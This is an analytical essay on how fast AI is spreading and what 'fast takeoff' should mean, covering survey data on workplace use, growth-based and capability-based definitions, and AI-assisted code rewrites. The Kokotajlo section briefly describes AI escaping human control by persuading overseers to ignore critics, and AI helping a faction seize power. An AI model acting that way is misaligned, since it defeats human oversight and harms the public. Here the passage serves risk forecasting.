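Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that these comparisons show faster adoption, because trying a chatbot is so easy. In a passage quoted in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they object that the usual figures leave out how many hours people use AI and how much more a computer cost. They report that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. They think AI may have spread much more slowly than the personal computer, depending on the measure.

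Nobody can test that last suggestion properly, because the 1984 question asked workers only whether they used a computer. It is plausible, though, because many of the early users were secretaries and other office staff, many of whom probably spent a large part of the day at the keyboard. Employers also had to decide that a computer was worth its price before workers could use one, while a worker today can count as an AI user after trying a free chatbot. Bick and colleagues therefore accept that equal adoption rates don't imply equal benefits. They add that the low cost may also help AI spread faster, which would still count as faster adoption.

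AI use at work has become more intensive since 2024, from a low base. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the latest figures from the same survey. The share of employed adults who had used AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of all work hours in which people used AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, and the share of hours it saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2%.

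Roughly three-quarters of the growth in assisted hours came from new users, and the rest came from heavier use. Dividing the hours by the number of weekly users, and assuming those users work average hours, shows that they used AI for about 14.5% of their working time at the start and 16% at the end. In a 40-hour week, that is a rise from just under six hours to about six and a half. Data on daily use look similar. Allen reports that 12% of workers used AI every working day in November 2025, about a third more than a year earlier. The total number of users also grew by about a third, so daily users made up 29% of all work users in both years.

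The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that spending on AI and computing activity have grown much faster than the number of users. Epoch AI, using data up to mid-2025, reports that the revenues of the leading AI companies were growing several-fold each year. It estimates from the records of Ramp, a corporate card company, that nearly 40% of American businesses were paying for AI. Curious people trying AI for free cannot explain growth in what businesses pay. Epoch AI also calculates that the amount of text OpenAI's systems processed per user may have risen as much as twentyfold between late 2023 and late 2024.

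Epoch AI also found contrary evidence. Only about 5.5% of ChatGPT's users paid for it in January 2024, and the share fell to 4% by April 2025 because the number of free users grew faster. Pew surveys showed little change between 2022 and 2024 in how often people used language models. Gallup, however, found that the share of workers using AI at least a few times a week rose from 11% in 2023 to 19% in mid-2025 and 28% by February 2026. The volume of text is also only a rough guide to usefulness, since it rises whenever models write longer answers.

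Surveys of working time could still miss some of the heaviest use. When a company connects an AI model to its own software, the model can process thousands of documents without any employee using a chatbot. Appel and colleagues found that 77% of business use of Claude through such connections involved handing over whole tasks, compared with about half of use on the chatbot's website. A worker who has completely automated a task may report fewer hours with AI than a colleague who still does it with a chatbot's help. As AI does more work unattended, hours of use will become a worse measure of how much firms depend on it.

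For now, most firms and workers use AI for a narrow range of tasks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of their ten most important tasks they used AI for. More than 20% of workers used AI for their job in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% did in only one out of six. The share of workers using AI did not exceed 70% for any task. Many workers therefore don't use AI even though others doing nearly identical work do.

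### What do the productivity and employment data show?

If AI saves 2.2% of all work hours, it should have made the economy slightly more productive. In 2024, Bick and colleagues measured time savings of 1.4% of hours and estimated that these could raise productivity by 1.1%. At the same ratio, savings of 2.2% would raise productivity by about 1.7%, or roughly half a percent for each year since ChatGPT appeared. An effect that small would be hard to separate from everything else that has affected productivity over so short a period.

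The estimate could also be too high or too low. Workers report their own savings by choosing from a list how many extra hours they would have needed without AI, and they may guess badly. Time saved writing a report adds nothing to output if the worker spends it waiting for a colleague. But the survey question also doesn't capture improvements in the quality of the work, or work that AI does without a person involved.

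Industry data suggest a larger effect, but it is suspiciously large. The St. Louis Fed article compares each American industry's productivity growth between late 2022 and late 2025 with its trend before the pandemic. Industries where the share of workers using AI was 10 percentage points higher had about 2.9 points more growth over the period. The reported time savings would account for only about half a point of that. Some of the rest may be benefits that workers don't notice, but it seems more likely that industries that were already doing well adopted AI sooner. Bick and his co-authors say the estimate isn't causal, though they found a similar pattern among European firms.

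Executives see much less, and most told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had had no effect. Those answers are compatible with a small average gain, since few managers would notice a change of 1 or 2% and attribute it to AI.

Effects on employment seem to appear in some groups of workers but not in the totals. Esposito and Zhang found no sign through early 2026 that American industries more exposed to language models had lost more jobs at existing workplaces or gained more at new ones. The St. Louis Fed article found no clear link between adoption and employment either. A Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, which Esposito and Zhang cite, ruled out effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours two years after adoption.

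Young workers may be an exception. Esposito and Zhang cite a finding by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers. A tracker that applies the same method to data from online career profiles showed a 20% gap by August 2026. Workers this young are a small part of the workforce, so a drop of this size could easily go unnoticed in an industry's total employment.

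Esposito and Zhang simulated a large improvement in AI that all firms could use at once, and total paid hours fell by 4.6%. When they spread the same improvement over seven years, hours fell by less than 0.25% before recovering, because existing firms had time to expand and new products created work. Their payroll data are evidence against the sudden version, but aren't enough to distinguish the gradual version from no effect.

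### What does fast early adoption predict?

The number of early users is a poor predictor of how much a technology will eventually change the economy. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab calls widespread adoption "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a broader economic impact. A few firms could use a technology to transform a large industry even if most people never used it, and everyone could use a chatbot to polish emails without changing how any firm works.

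American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, soon after the share of workers using computers had reached 46% by 1993. Employers had by then had twelve years since the IBM PC to buy software, train staff and reorganise offices. AI has now reached almost the same share of workers, only three and a half years after ChatGPT. It should produce a surge in productivity growth soon if the computer surge depended on the number of users, but if that surge depended on the years of reorganisation, as it seems to have done in electrified factories, fast adoption brings the next one forward only by letting firms start reorganising sooner.

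Early users seem to find more uses for AI over time. Bick and colleagues found that experienced users apply AI to more of their tasks, and that people whose main tasks suit AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks. They suggest that learning to use AI takes effort once, after which each further use takes little. If they are right, existing users should apply AI to more tasks even if few new people start using it. The evidence is only suggestive, because people who like new technology would both start earlier and use it for more things.

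Fast adoption also means that improvements can reach many people almost at once. A factory owner in 1910 had to buy and install a better motor, but an AI company's customers can often switch to a better model by changing a setting. Epoch AI found that on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models, nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models moved to the newest one within two months, although users of Google's models switched less completely. Many millions of people would therefore be able to use a much more capable AI system as soon as it was released.

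## What should "crazy fast" mean in a forecast?

In 2024 Jason Crawford, who writes the newsletter Roots of Progress, guessed from the history of steam engines and electric motors that the transition to an economy built around AI would take decades. He meant this as a caution to people who expected it sooner. One reader accepted his argument but replied that decades would be remarkably quick, since farming took millennia to spread and industry took centuries. A newborn, the reader added, might finish graduate school just as human work lost nearly all its economic value. The two disagreed only about whether to call that pace fast. Another reader asked what would count as the end of the transition.

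Ideas of what is fast have also changed. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI will transform the economy over decades now counts as a forecast of slow change. Before ChatGPT, according to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, most people would have considered AI emerging over decades quite fast.

The names of the milestones are also used inconsistently. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra described a conference panel whose moderator asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do everything humans can. Seven of the ten panellists thought AGI would probably exist by 2030, but eight then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade. When Cotra asked how both could be true, some of them switched to a much weaker definition of AGI, under which it more or less existed already.

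Cotra uses "crazy fast" for the kind of change that sceptics think it is naive to expect. Tom Davidson, who studied the speed of AI progress for the funder Open Philanthropy, treats world economic growth of 5% a year as a good sign that "crazy stuff is happening". Others reserve such words for growth of 1,000% a year. The world economy would double in 14 years at 5% and in three and a half months at 1,000%, so two people who both predict "crazy" growth can have in mind doubling times that differ by a factor of about fifty.

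### Definitions based on economic growth

Economic output is the most common yardstick. A steady growth rate g, written as a fraction, corresponds to a doubling time of

T = ln(2) / ln(1 + g)

At 2% a year, the doubling time T is 0.693 / 0.0198, or 35 years. The common shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage works well at low growth rates but fails at the rates in dispute here. For growth of 1,000% a year, it gives 26 days, but the correct figure is about three and a half months.

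Cotra has defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere that it was profitable. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, so her definition implies growth of about 30%, which economists often use as the threshold for explosive growth. Her definition doesn't require anyone to have adopted the software yet, so software could meet it on the day it arrived, while companies were still deciding whether to buy it and growth was still 3%. Someone who forecasts explosive growth is predicting that growth will actually reach 30%, so they also have to allow for how long people will take to adopt the software.

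A threshold of 30% annual growth also needs a duration. One year at that rate would grow the world economy about as much as 13 years at 2%, while ten years would make it nearly 14 times as large.

A forecaster can measure the time between two thresholds instead of using just one. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* measures how long annual growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%, excluding growth that is only recovery from a war or disaster. World growth last averaged more than 5% over five years in 1974, and Davidson expects people would struggle to keep up with events at 20%. He concedes that both numbers are fairly arbitrary. His summary for Open Philanthropy mentions a range of 5% to 30% instead, which would give a longer time for the same events.

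"Takeoff" in Davidson's title usually means the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming amount. AI Impacts, a research group, reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A slow one lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. But it is rarely clear which events would mark the beginning or end of a takeoff.

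In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that compares doublings of world output instead. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. In a slow takeoff, an eight-year doubling should likewise come before the first two-year doubling. The test only makes sense if the four years end before the one year begins, because output would nearly always double over any four-year period that included the one-year doubling.

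A takeoff would be slow if world output grew by 15%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 100% in five successive years, because output would grow 2.7-fold in the first four years before doubling in the fifth. It would be fast if the growth rates were 3%, 3%, 4%, 10% and 100%, because output would rise by only 21% before the year in which it doubled.

Christiano's "slow" therefore describes how much warning we would get, not how fast the economy would grow. A four-year doubling requires average growth of 19% a year, which most economists would call astonishing. The test also has no clear answer if output never doubles in a year, as would happen if growth sped up to an explosive 30% a year and stayed there.

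Davidson turns the test into a ratio by dividing each doubling time by the next. He calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. In his figures for world output, the doubling time fell from 539 years between 1100 and 1500 to 223 years between 1500 and 1820, a ratio of 2.4. The ratios stayed between 2 and 3 until the First World War and have been below 2 since, so even the industrial revolution was not a fast takeoff by this measure. AI Impacts found that a ratio above 4 was plausible around the time people took up farming, but estimates of output that far back are very rough.

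### A century of progress in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse measure speed by discoveries and inventions. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. A century's worth here means what people would invent by 2125 if progress continued at about the rate of the past hundred years.

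To show what this would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse squeeze the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. Scientists discover nuclear fission about 200 days before the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. People would hardly notice if every process, including their own thinking and talking, ran ten times as fast. But people would probably speed up much less than technology, so MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine the past century with every invention arriving on its actual date, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

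This definition translates into growth only if output keeps pace with invention. At 2% a year, output grows 7.2-fold in a century. To do the same in ten years, it has to grow by

1.02^(100/10) − 1 = 21.9% a year

Fitting a century of growth into a decade would take about 22% growth a year if the baseline is 2%, the typical rate in leading economies. That is slightly more than ten times 2% because growth compounds. With world output growth of 3% as the baseline, the required rate is 34%. Only the second rate exceeds the usual threshold for explosive growth, so a forecast of "a century in a decade" is ambiguous unless it names a baseline.

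How much growth a "year of progress" represents also depends on which years are counted. Cotra thinks there is a pretty good chance that by 2050 the world will differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers, which she describes as 10,000 years of progress in 25. This compresses time by a factor of 400, compared with ten for a century in a decade, but it requires only a little over twice the annual growth rate, because most of those 10,000 years had very little growth. Davidson's figures imply only about fifteen doublings of world output between 5000 BC and 2019. Fitting fifteen doublings into 25 years would take one every twenty months, or growth of about 52% a year, sustained for 25 years rather than ten.

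| Growth per year | Doubling time | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | Leading economies over the past century or more |
| 2.3% | 30 years | The same with 0.3 points added, a low forecast of AI's effect |
| 3% | 23 years | Recent growth in world output |
| 5% | 14 years | Where Davidson's growth measure starts |
| 19% | 4 years | The slower doubling in Christiano's test |
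| 20% | 3.8 years | Where Davidson's growth measure ends |
| 22% | 3.5 years | A century of 2% growth in ten years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | The usual threshold for explosive growth |
| 52% | 1.7 years | Fifteen doublings in 25 years |
| 100% | 1 year | The faster doubling in Christiano's test |
| 1,000% | 3.5 months | A high forecast of peak growth |

The low and high forecasts come from the 80,000 Hours interview, in which the host, Rob Wiblin, described the range of views among thoughtful people who have studied the question. Several definitions fall between 19% and 30%, so people who use them often mean roughly the same pace. They differ much more over what has to happen before they would say that pace had been reached.

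### Definitions based on what AI can do

Growth depends on laws, factories and customers as well as on AI. Davidson therefore distinguishes how quickly AI's capabilities improve from how quickly its effects on the world grow, and concentrates on capabilities because they are easier to forecast. His main measure starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could do the same for all of them. Nearly every word in it has a special meaning:

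- A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could do remotely or does with their brain. It includes a plumber's decision about how to fix a leak, but not the physical work of fixing it.
- The percentages are shares of pay. If 3% of everything people earned in 2020 was for time spent writing emails, then writing emails counts for 3%.
- "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority.
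- "Automate" means that there is enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as it would take to replace everyone who does the task.

Davidson starts at 20% because a single success, such as driverless vehicles, might account for 5%, and AI that could do 50% might already be transforming the economy. Workers receive about half of the world's output of roughly $100 trillion a year, so automating a fifth of their work would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

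Davidson's model gives a median of about three years from 20% to 100%, with the middle 80% of results between 0.8 and 12.5 years. But the model leaves out delays between developing an AI system and putting it to use, so he could be right about the three years even if Crawford is right that the economic transition will take decades.

Davidson acknowledges that nobody has a straightforward way to measure these percentages. His list of tasks will also gradually go out of date as people find new kinds of work. Using current work instead creates a different problem. The entrepreneur Steve Newman has suggested tracking the share of problems on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that AI solves without human help. Cotra likes the idea but points out that once AI can solve one type of problem, programmers will hand over every problem of that type, so the remaining problems will be the ones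 AI can't solve, however good it has become.

In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in 2026, Cotra defined three AI milestones for any sector by asking what would happen if all the people left, rather than by listing tasks. AI reaches adequacy when the sector could still produce something, however little, with no people in it. Farming is nowhere near this, since tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle. AI reaches parity when removing it would slow the sector down more than removing the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would raise productivity, as has already happened in chess, where a human partner makes a computer play worse.

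Cotra expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within one more year. So even in one person's forecast, "AI takes over AI research" could be about two years away or about five, depending on the milestone. She warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

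### Three hard cases

Events can satisfy one part of a definition of "crazy fast" and not another. American workers already use generative AI widely, with little visible effect on economic growth. By mid-2026, 45% of workers used it for their jobs, but by their own account it saved only 2.2% of all working hours. There is a good case that adoption has been crazy fast, but none yet that growth has.

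AI companies could also make large advances that they use only internally. Cotra worries that they will use their best systems almost entirely to develop better ones, so that most of the effects on everyone else come late and all at once. Economic output would look normal in the meantime. Davidson's measure could rise from 20% to 100% during this period, because it counts work that AI could readily do, even if nobody has used it for that work.

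In the remaining case, AI transforms one sector while productivity in the others stays the same. If AI makes workers in a sector that employs 10% of the workforce ten times as productive, the economy can produce what it did before with 91% of its workers. If the other 9% go back to work and output of everything grows in the same proportion, total output rises by about 10%. Spread over five years, this adds less than two percentage points to annual growth, so world growth would still be below 5% despite the upheaval in that industry. Even if the sector needed no workers at all, total output would rise by only 11%.

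| Definition | Mass use, no extra growth | Leap inside AI companies | One sector transformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers using AI | Fast | Little change | Fast in that sector |
| World growth of 30% | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| Christiano's test | No result yet | No result yet | No result yet |
| From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Says little | Could be complete | May not even have started |
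| A century of progress in a decade | Not reached | In AI research at most | In one field |

No definition gets all three cases right, because the definitions measure different things. Someone planning job retraining would need to know that a sector had been transformed long before the change showed up in world output. Total output probably matters more to a finance ministry estimating tax revenue.

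### Could the decisive events come before growth?

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, objects more fundamentally to using output as a measure. He argues that people who worry about catastrophe from AI should care most about the "point of no return", the time when humanity loses most of its ability to reduce the danger. Advances in AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two might result from different advances and after different delays, so there is no particular reason to expect them at the same time.

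Kokotajlo gives several reasons why growth might come later. Before AI can speed up the whole economy, it has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and companies have to design and test products and build factories. A single very capable system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive for most jobs, but might be good enough to guide a political faction to power. Conquest can also be quicker than economic change. Cortés, for example, conquered Mexico in about two years. Rival governments might keep their best AI secret instead of selling it. AI trying to escape human control might not need to conquer anything if it could persuade those in charge to keep ignoring the people worried about it.

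Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but on his reading of the data, world output was still following its ancient trend and did not clearly take off until around 1850. One commenter objected that growth of 0.14% a year was already high for the time. Kokotajlo disputed the figure, but added that he chose 1700 because it was when an observer could first have noticed that something was happening, and that by then it was too late for the colonised.

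Growth of 0.14% a year doubles output every 495 years, so the argument is about a change that no one alive at the time could have felt. Davidson's figures show output growing more than twice as fast between 1500 and 1820 as in the four centuries before. But they treat those 320 years as one interval, so we can't tell from them whether growth sped up before or after the conquests. The example shows that power can shift dramatically while growth is still tiny by modern standards. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the conquerors' advantages included horses, ships and disease as well as economic output.

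Kokotajlo would rather judge takeoff by how much warning people get, how many different groups have advanced AI, how worried the public is, and how strange the world has become. He accepts that these are hard to measure, but he thinks it is better to try to make the right definition more precise than to settle for a precise definition of the wrong thing.

Davidson agrees that output can be a late signal and can differ from what AI is able to do. In his model, with machines, buildings and technology held fixed, even an unlimited amount of AI thinking could raise output only about fourfold, because tasks such as building a house also require physical work. He still finds output useful because it is related to military power, technological progress and the world's capacity to produce things. He also expects growth to stay steady or slow down if AI doesn't become much more advanced, so a sharp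 rise with no other obvious cause would be good evidence of AI's effects. Statisticians also already publish output figures for nearly every country, while no one publishes the share of tasks that AI could do.

How late the signal would be depends on how fast AI's contribution to output grows. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually for years while producing only a tiny part of world output, and then quickly come to produce most of it. Growth would jump, and the takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's test even though the technology had developed slowly.

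One reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers an economy in which AI can do everything people can, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output rises from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from two to four times human output. In the four years before that, AI output grows from almost nothing to 100% of human output, which nearly doubles the total, and ordinary human growth supplies the remaining increase. The four-year doubling therefore comes first, so the takeoff counts as slow.

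The result changes if AI output grows tenfold each year, because the first one-year doubling then comes much earlier. It happens when AI goes from 12.5% of human output to 125% and the total rises from 1.125 to 2.25. Over the previous four years the total would have grown by only about 27%, even with human output rising by 3% a year. The dividing line in this simple economy is AI output growing a little more than threefold a year. People watching total output would get several years' warning if AI output grew more slowly than that, and much less if it grew faster.

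Neither calculation addresses Kokotajlo's worry about a seizure of power, which might happen while AI's share of output was still small. Output is a good measure for forecasting when people will become richer or lose their jobs. A forecaster mainly worried about losing control of AI should use output only alongside measures of what AI can do and who controls it.

### The first place to change and the last

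Some of the disagreement about speed comes from looking at different parts of the economy. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss a world in which AI runs companies, which Narayanan expects to come gradually, over decades. Cotra replies that they are asking almost opposite questions, and explains the difference with two terms from logic. A claim with a universal quantifier, such as "AI has replaced every last job", is true only if it holds in every case. A claim with an existential quantifier, such as "AI has had explosive consequences somewhere", is true if it holds in at least one.

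The last job to change will be wherever people are most cautious, perhaps in medicine, law or another heavily regulated field. Cotra doesn't dispute that this could take a very long time, but she is more interested in where the first explosive effects might appear. They could well come from harmful or illegal uses, since criminals don't wait for regulators to approve a technology or for customers to feel comfortable with it. Narayanan agrees that the world would face massive risks before it was fully automated, but he thinks many of them, such as engineered pandemics, exist without AI, and that it is unclear how much AI adds.

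These answers can be far apart even for a single ordinary product that follows the S-shaped adoption curve. With the steepness from the earlier example, 0.44 a year, adoption takes about 5 years to go from 1% to 10% of its ceiling, and about 21 years to go from 1% to 99%. Cotra's first place to change might change before the curve reaches 1%.

The distinction also helps in interpreting Crawford's "decades". Horses lasted on farms for two hundred years after Newcomen's engine, but farms were among the last places to change, and mines had steam pumps from the beginning. The history of slow transitions is therefore a better guide to when AI will have reached the whole economy than to when it will first have a dramatic effect in one part of it.

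### One question or many indicators?

Forecasters like questions with definite answers because they can score them afterwards. Narayanan thinks this leads them to ask very narrow questions. He believes that the outside world puts a speed limit on AI, since AI systems have to learn many jobs by doing them in real organisations, where mistakes can have serious consequences. He accepts that this idea is too vague for Metaculus, a website where people forecast precisely worded questions, but thinks it can still be tested. He proposes that people with different worldviews each say what they expect to see across a range of indicators, then collect the data and judge which worldview fits better.

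Cotra and Narayanan identified several indicators on which their predictions differ. If AI systems trained on games and other simulations proved good at messy real tasks, such as booking travel, Narayanan would treat that as evidence against his speed limit. He would find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even one too slow and expensive to sell, because he doesn't expect cost to be a barrier for long. He would also change his views substantially if records from inside AI companies showed that they were letting AI lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money.

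A set of indicators suits the hard cases better than any single measure. Mass use without growth would show up as high adoption and flat output, and a leap inside AI companies would show up as internal records very different from the national statistics. The weakness is that someone still has to weigh the indicators against each other. With enough of them, some will favour each side, and people tend to give more weight to those that support their own view. Both sides could reduce this problem by deciding in advance which results would count against them, as Narayanan did in these examples, and how much each result would matter.

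Single questions are still useful, because each indicator has to be precise enough for both sides to agree on what happened. The indicators could include the growth rate of world output, the share of work hours in which people use AI, and the doubling time of the world's stock of robots.

### A sample forecast

A forecast about speed should name what the forecaster is measuring, what it did in the past, when the clock starts and stops, and what the forecast takes for granted. Here is one that does:

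Inflation-adjusted world output will grow by at least 30% in some calendar year, compared with about 3% a year over the past century. This will happen within ten years of the first year in which AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by 2020 pay, if governments do not stop companies from developing or selling more capable AI.

A forecaster would attach a probability to it. To see how much the wording matters, consider an invented future in which AI could automate 20% of tasks in year 0 and 100% in year 3, and the world economy grows as follows:

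| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 3% | 3% | 3% | 4% | 5% | 7% | 10% | 14% | 20% | 25% | 30% |

The sample forecast comes true in year 10, just in time. Someone who measured AI's capabilities instead of output would say the transition took three years.

The baseline matters because people often state forecasts as multiples. "Ten times the normal rate" means 30% if normal is the world's 3%, but 20% if normal is the 2% of leading economies, and this world reaches 20% two years earlier. A longer baseline wouldn't change the date, but it might make the forecast seem less outlandish, because growth has already risen about twentyfold since 3000 BC, when Cotra puts it at perhaps 0.1% a year.

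Counting from when growth reaches 5% has the advantage that statisticians could tell when that happened, which they can't do for a share of cognitive tasks. But it moves the start to year 4, so the same transition takes six years instead of ten. If we also use Davidson's endpoint of 20% growth, it takes four years.

The sample forecast also requires only one year of 30% growth. Growth averages about 20% over the five years to year 10, so a forecast that required a five-year average of 30% would not yet have come true. Output in year 10 is about three times its level in year 0, which is equivalent to 56 years of growth at 2%, not a century of growth in a decade. The economy has completed a four-year doubling by the end of year 10, so the takeoff will count as slow on Christiano's test if output later doubles within a year. If the last hospitals and courts to reorganise around AI do so in year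 25, anyone who dates the end of the transition to when the last job changes would say that it took 25 years.

The condition can change the answer as much as the dates do. Cotra's definition assumes that people use AI everywhere it is profitable, which removes most of the delay between capability and growth, so software in this world might meet the definition as early as year 3. The sample forecast assumes only that governments don't intervene. On that assumption, a forecaster might give 30% growth within the ten years a 50% chance, but also see a 30% chance that governments will intervene. If intervention would rule out such growth, the forecaster should give it an overall chance of only 35%.

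## Could AI remove the delays that slowed earlier technologies?

A technology that already works can still spread slowly because it costs too much, because few people know how to use it, or because firms have to reorganise around it. Regulation, legal liability and distrust can also slow adoption. Capable AI might shorten several of these delays, since it could do much of the work of adopting a technology. The case for speed rests on three claims: AI needs little new equipment from its users, it can supply the labour to install itself, and it will increasingly replace workers instead of assisting them. All three are at least partly true, but none removes legal requirements, such as a rule that a doctor must sign a prescription.

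### Equipment and skills

Factory owners who wanted electricity had to buy motors and often generate their own power. Andrew McAfee, a research scientist at MIT, expects generative AI to affect growth sooner than earlier general-purpose technologies did, because its users already own most of what they need. Stackpole reports in *The impact of generative AI as a general-purpose technology* that McAfee points to people's existing internet-connected devices and their ability to give AI instructions in ordinary language. In a 2023 survey of 14,000 people, 28% said they used generative AI at work, over half of them without their employer's formal approval, whereas workers could not have installed electric motors in a factory without the owner knowing.

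Companies still have to build data centres for AI. The Tribune's *AI growth outpacing infrastructure, organisational change, creating new bottlenecks* reports a McKinsey Global Institute estimate that investment in them could reach $7 trillion between 2025 and 2030. But AI companies and their investors pay this up front and customers pay as they use the service, so a small firm can start using AI without a large outlay.

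AI can also supply skills that its users lack. In *I Shipped a Rust Binary. I Can't Write Rust*, Danjou describes moving a company's software tool from Python to Rust, a programming language Danjou can barely read. An AI model wrote most of the Rust, and the team added it in more than forty pieces after a month of review. A few years ago, the lack of a Rust programmer would probably have ruled the project out. But Danjou was an experienced developer who knew what the tool should do and had tests to check whether the new version did it.

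Many people don't use AI capabilities that are already available to them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, report that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. They take this as evidence that "deployment is not diffusion". When OpenAI released GPT-5, ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically, although users had learned nothing new. That rise gives some support to forecasts of fast adoption.

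Narayanan and Kapoor also have an explanation for why AI seems to be spreading faster than they think it is. In the 1990s, most households waited years for computer prices to fall, and had practised using the internet at work or at a friend's house before they bought one. New AI features reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them, and mostly decide not to. On this view, instant access has made diffusion only slightly faster, even though the change feels overwhelming.

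### Can AI install itself?

When factories electrified, reorganising them took much longer than buying the equipment, so what matters most is whether AI can speed up reorganisation. There is a simple argument that it can. Fitting a new technology into a firm takes hours of skilled work, such as connecting databases, rewriting software and drafting new procedures. If AI does this work, the job takes less time, and each improvement in AI shortens it further.

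How much time this saves depends on how much of the delay consists of such work. If AI can do a share s of the project a times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/a)

Suppose a reorganisation would take five years, with three spent on technical work and two on negotiating over jobs, retraining staff and waiting for contracts to expire. If AI does the technical work ten times as fast, the whole project takes 2.3 years, which is a little over twice as fast. Even if AI did the technical work instantly, the project would still take two years.

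Some of the best evidence on the technical part comes from software. Programmers long considered rewriting a large program a classic mistake. In 2000, the programmer Joel Spolsky called Netscape's decision to rewrite its code the worst strategic mistake a software company could make. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) cites his criticism and lists five companies that carried out or announced major rewrites in 2026, including Shopify, Discord and X.

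The fastest was at Bun, which makes a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. Its founder, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from Zig to Rust, a language that automatically prevents many of the memory errors that kept causing crashes and leaks. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes Sumner's estimate that rewriting the 535,496 lines of Zig would take a small team a year, with no benefit to users in the meantime. In May 2026 Sumner did it in 11 days with Anthropic's AI, Claude. In an account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Sumner says he spent most of that time reading the output for mistakes and having Claude adjust the process that produced them.

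Writing the code took eleven days instead of the estimated year, which is about 33 times as fast, but the project was still unfinished. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) found that as of 27 July Bun had not put out a regular release with the new code, after releasing something every month since late 2022. About a week earlier, Willison had noticed that only a test version contained it. The number of unresolved changes proposed by Bun's automated account had nearly doubled in 18 days, from 1,277 to 2,475. By 27 July, twelve weeks had passed since Sumner began, so the whole project was at most about four times as fast as the estimate. The AI alone cost $165,000, which Lockwood points out is far more than many volunteer projects could afford.

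GitHub's rewrite was slower but more orderly. The company moved the software behind its own coding agent to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says that GitHub could not have afforded a rewrite on this scale before AI agents. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 sets of changes, with automated tests and human review, and that GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout. Engineer's Codex gives an estimate that a whole team would once have needed a year or two, which would mean AI made the project about four to seven times as fast.

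Both estimates of the old pace come from people with a commercial interest in the result. Bun (2026) discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and GitHub sells the AI tool it used. But even if they exaggerate by a factor of two, AI has sped up a kind of work that was often too slow to attempt.

It is less clear how far this extends beyond software. Bun already had a large set of tests that could run against both the old program and the new one, so the AI could find many of its own mistakes. A hospital or an insurer has no such test for a new way of working. Osmani (2026) warns in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* that even in old software, much of what matters is staff knowledge and other teams' expectations, which the code doesn't record. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that much of what an organisation's members know is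 unwritten, so each organisation may have to learn separately how to use AI.

Moving a program to another language is also easier than reorganising work. Danjou calls it a translation, because it keeps the decisions that earlier programmers made, and thinks that redesigning a program from scratch is still very likely to make a project fail. A translation is more like the Connecticut mill's switch to one large motor than the later redesign of factories, so we can't learn much from the software rewrites about how much AI can speed up a reorganisation.

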